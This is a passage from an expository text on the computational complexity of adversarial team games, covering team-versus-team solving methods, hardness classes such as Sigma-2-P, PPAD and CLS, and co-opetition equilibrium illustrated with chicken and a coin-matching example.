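| Kuhn poker, 12 cards | 33,001 | 24 | Out of memory | 0.9 seconds |

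The network is much faster in long games where partners hold few possible hands, and the list of plans is better in short games with many hands. Merging positions helps greatly in both. For Kuhn poker with eight cards, the unmerged game has about 618 million positions, while the network for the two partners has about 16 million links. The new method also works when both sides are teams, and it solved a version of liar's dice with three players on each side, while the program it was compared with handles only two partners against one opponent.

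### How hard the problem is in general

Deciding whether a team can guarantee at least a given payoff against a single opponent in a turn-based game is NP-complete, both when teammates use joint plans and when they randomise separately. A proposed strategy can be checked efficiently, because it is easy to compute the best reply of one opponent who forgets nothing, but finding a suitable strategy is hard.

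When both sides are teams, checking becomes hard too, because finding the opposing team's best reply may itself involve a puzzle like the one with the hidden condition. Carminati and colleagues prove that the two levels of coordination now differ in computational difficulty. With separate randomisation, the question is complete for Sigma-2-P, the class of questions of the form "is there a choice that holds up against every possible reply?", where both the choices and the replies are too numerous to list. With joint plans, it is complete for Delta-2-P, the class of problems that a computer could solve in polynomial time if it could get immediate answers to a series of NP questions.

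Shared randomness makes the problem easier because joint strategies form a convex set. The computer can propose a mixture, get the opposing team's best reply from the helper, use it to rule out a region of mixtures, and repeat. It finds the exact value after polynomially many queries. Product strategies do not form a convex set, so a strong reply to one of them does not rule out others in the same way. Researchers believe, but have not proved, that Sigma-2-P contains harder problems than Delta-2-P.

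The best guarantee is a demanding goal, and a team might settle for any Nash equilibrium. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games*, determine how hard this is when everyone acts once and teammates randomise separately:

| Sides | Finding a Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|
| One player against one | Polynomial time |
| A team against one player | CLS-complete |
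| A team of two or more against another | PPAD-complete |

PPAD and CLS are classes of problems that always have a solution but no known fast general method. Finding an equilibrium of a two-player game that need not be zero-sum is PPAD-complete. CLS is a smaller class whose typical problems involve improving one smooth quantity in small steps until no small step helps.

The difficulty of finding an approximate equilibrium also depends on how small the error must be. When a team faces a single opponent, the problem is CLS-complete if the error must be exponentially small, but there are algorithms that run in time polynomial in the size of the game and 1 over the error. With two players on each side, no such algorithm exists unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time. Anagnostides and colleagues prove this by constructing games whose equilibria encode the solution of a circuit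 of logic gates. They leave open whether a fixed error, such as 1 percent, makes the problem easier.

The problem remains hard even if the payoff is a sum over pairs of players. Zero-sum polymatrix games are easy to solve because the players' payoffs from their pairwise games add up to zero. But two teammates who play each other both win or both lose, so the total is no longer zero. If each team had a shared coin hidden from the other team, the game would effectively have two players, and a linear program would solve it in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table.

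### Teammates with different payoffs

So far the partners have shared one payoff, so neither had a reason to depart from a good plan. *Co-opetition Equilibrium in Adversarial Team Games with Heterogeneous Utilities* (Zhang, 2026) studies teams whose members want different things, such as countries negotiating over a common threat.

Zhang's main example is chicken, with Aumann's payoffs, between two teammates whose opponent has only one sensible action. If the team maximised its total payoff, both members would always yield and get 12 between them, or 6 each. But each member would rather insist when the other yields, and if both insist, they get nothing.

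In a *co-opetition equilibrium*, the opponent's strategy is a best reply to the team's joint strategy, and no team member can gain by departing from the action the joint plan assigns them, given the opponent's strategy. The second condition also defines Aumann's correlated equilibrium, but here it applies only to the team. The opponent receives no signal, and his action is independent of the team's actions.

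In chicken, the best such plan has both members yield with probability 1/2 and has each insist alone with probability 1/4. A member told to yield expects 14/3 from either action, so has no reason to disobey. The team's total is 10.5, compared with 10 for Aumann's original scheme, 28/3 for the Nash equilibrium in which both randomise, and 9 for the equilibria in which one always insists. The total falls from 12 to 10.5 because each member must be willing to follow the plan. Zhang measures the loss from ignoring the members' differences as 10.5, which assumes that both abandon the plan at the same moment. If only one did, the team would still get 9.

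Every finite game of this kind has a co-opetition equilibrium, because every Nash equilibrium gives rise to one. Finding one is PPAD-complete, and finding the one with the highest total for the team is NP-hard. Zhang describes a class of zero-sum games, including all those with identical payoffs, in which a linear program finds the best one in polynomial time.

Unequal shares of a prize do not by themselves give partners a reason to abandon a coordinated plan. If Ada got three quarters of every win in the matching game and Bertrand one quarter, both would still want to match, and their shared coin would work as before. A side payment between them can give one partner such a reason. Suppose they split each win equally, but Bertrand must also pay Ada 0.3 whenever she says Heads. The payment does not change the team's total. When their coin shows Tails and the opponent is tossing a fair coin,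 Ada expects 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25 from saying Tails and 0.3 from saying Heads, so she abandons the plan and says Heads.

The shared coin is still part of a co-opetition equilibrium if the opponent says Tails at least 60 percent of the time. Ada then expects at least 0.3 from obeying it. The opponent loses half the time whatever he says, so he has no reason to prefer these odds to any others. If he goes back to saying Heads and Tails equally often, he does no worse while the plan holds, but Ada no longer has a reason to follow it. Once she always says Heads, he can say Tails every time and never lose.
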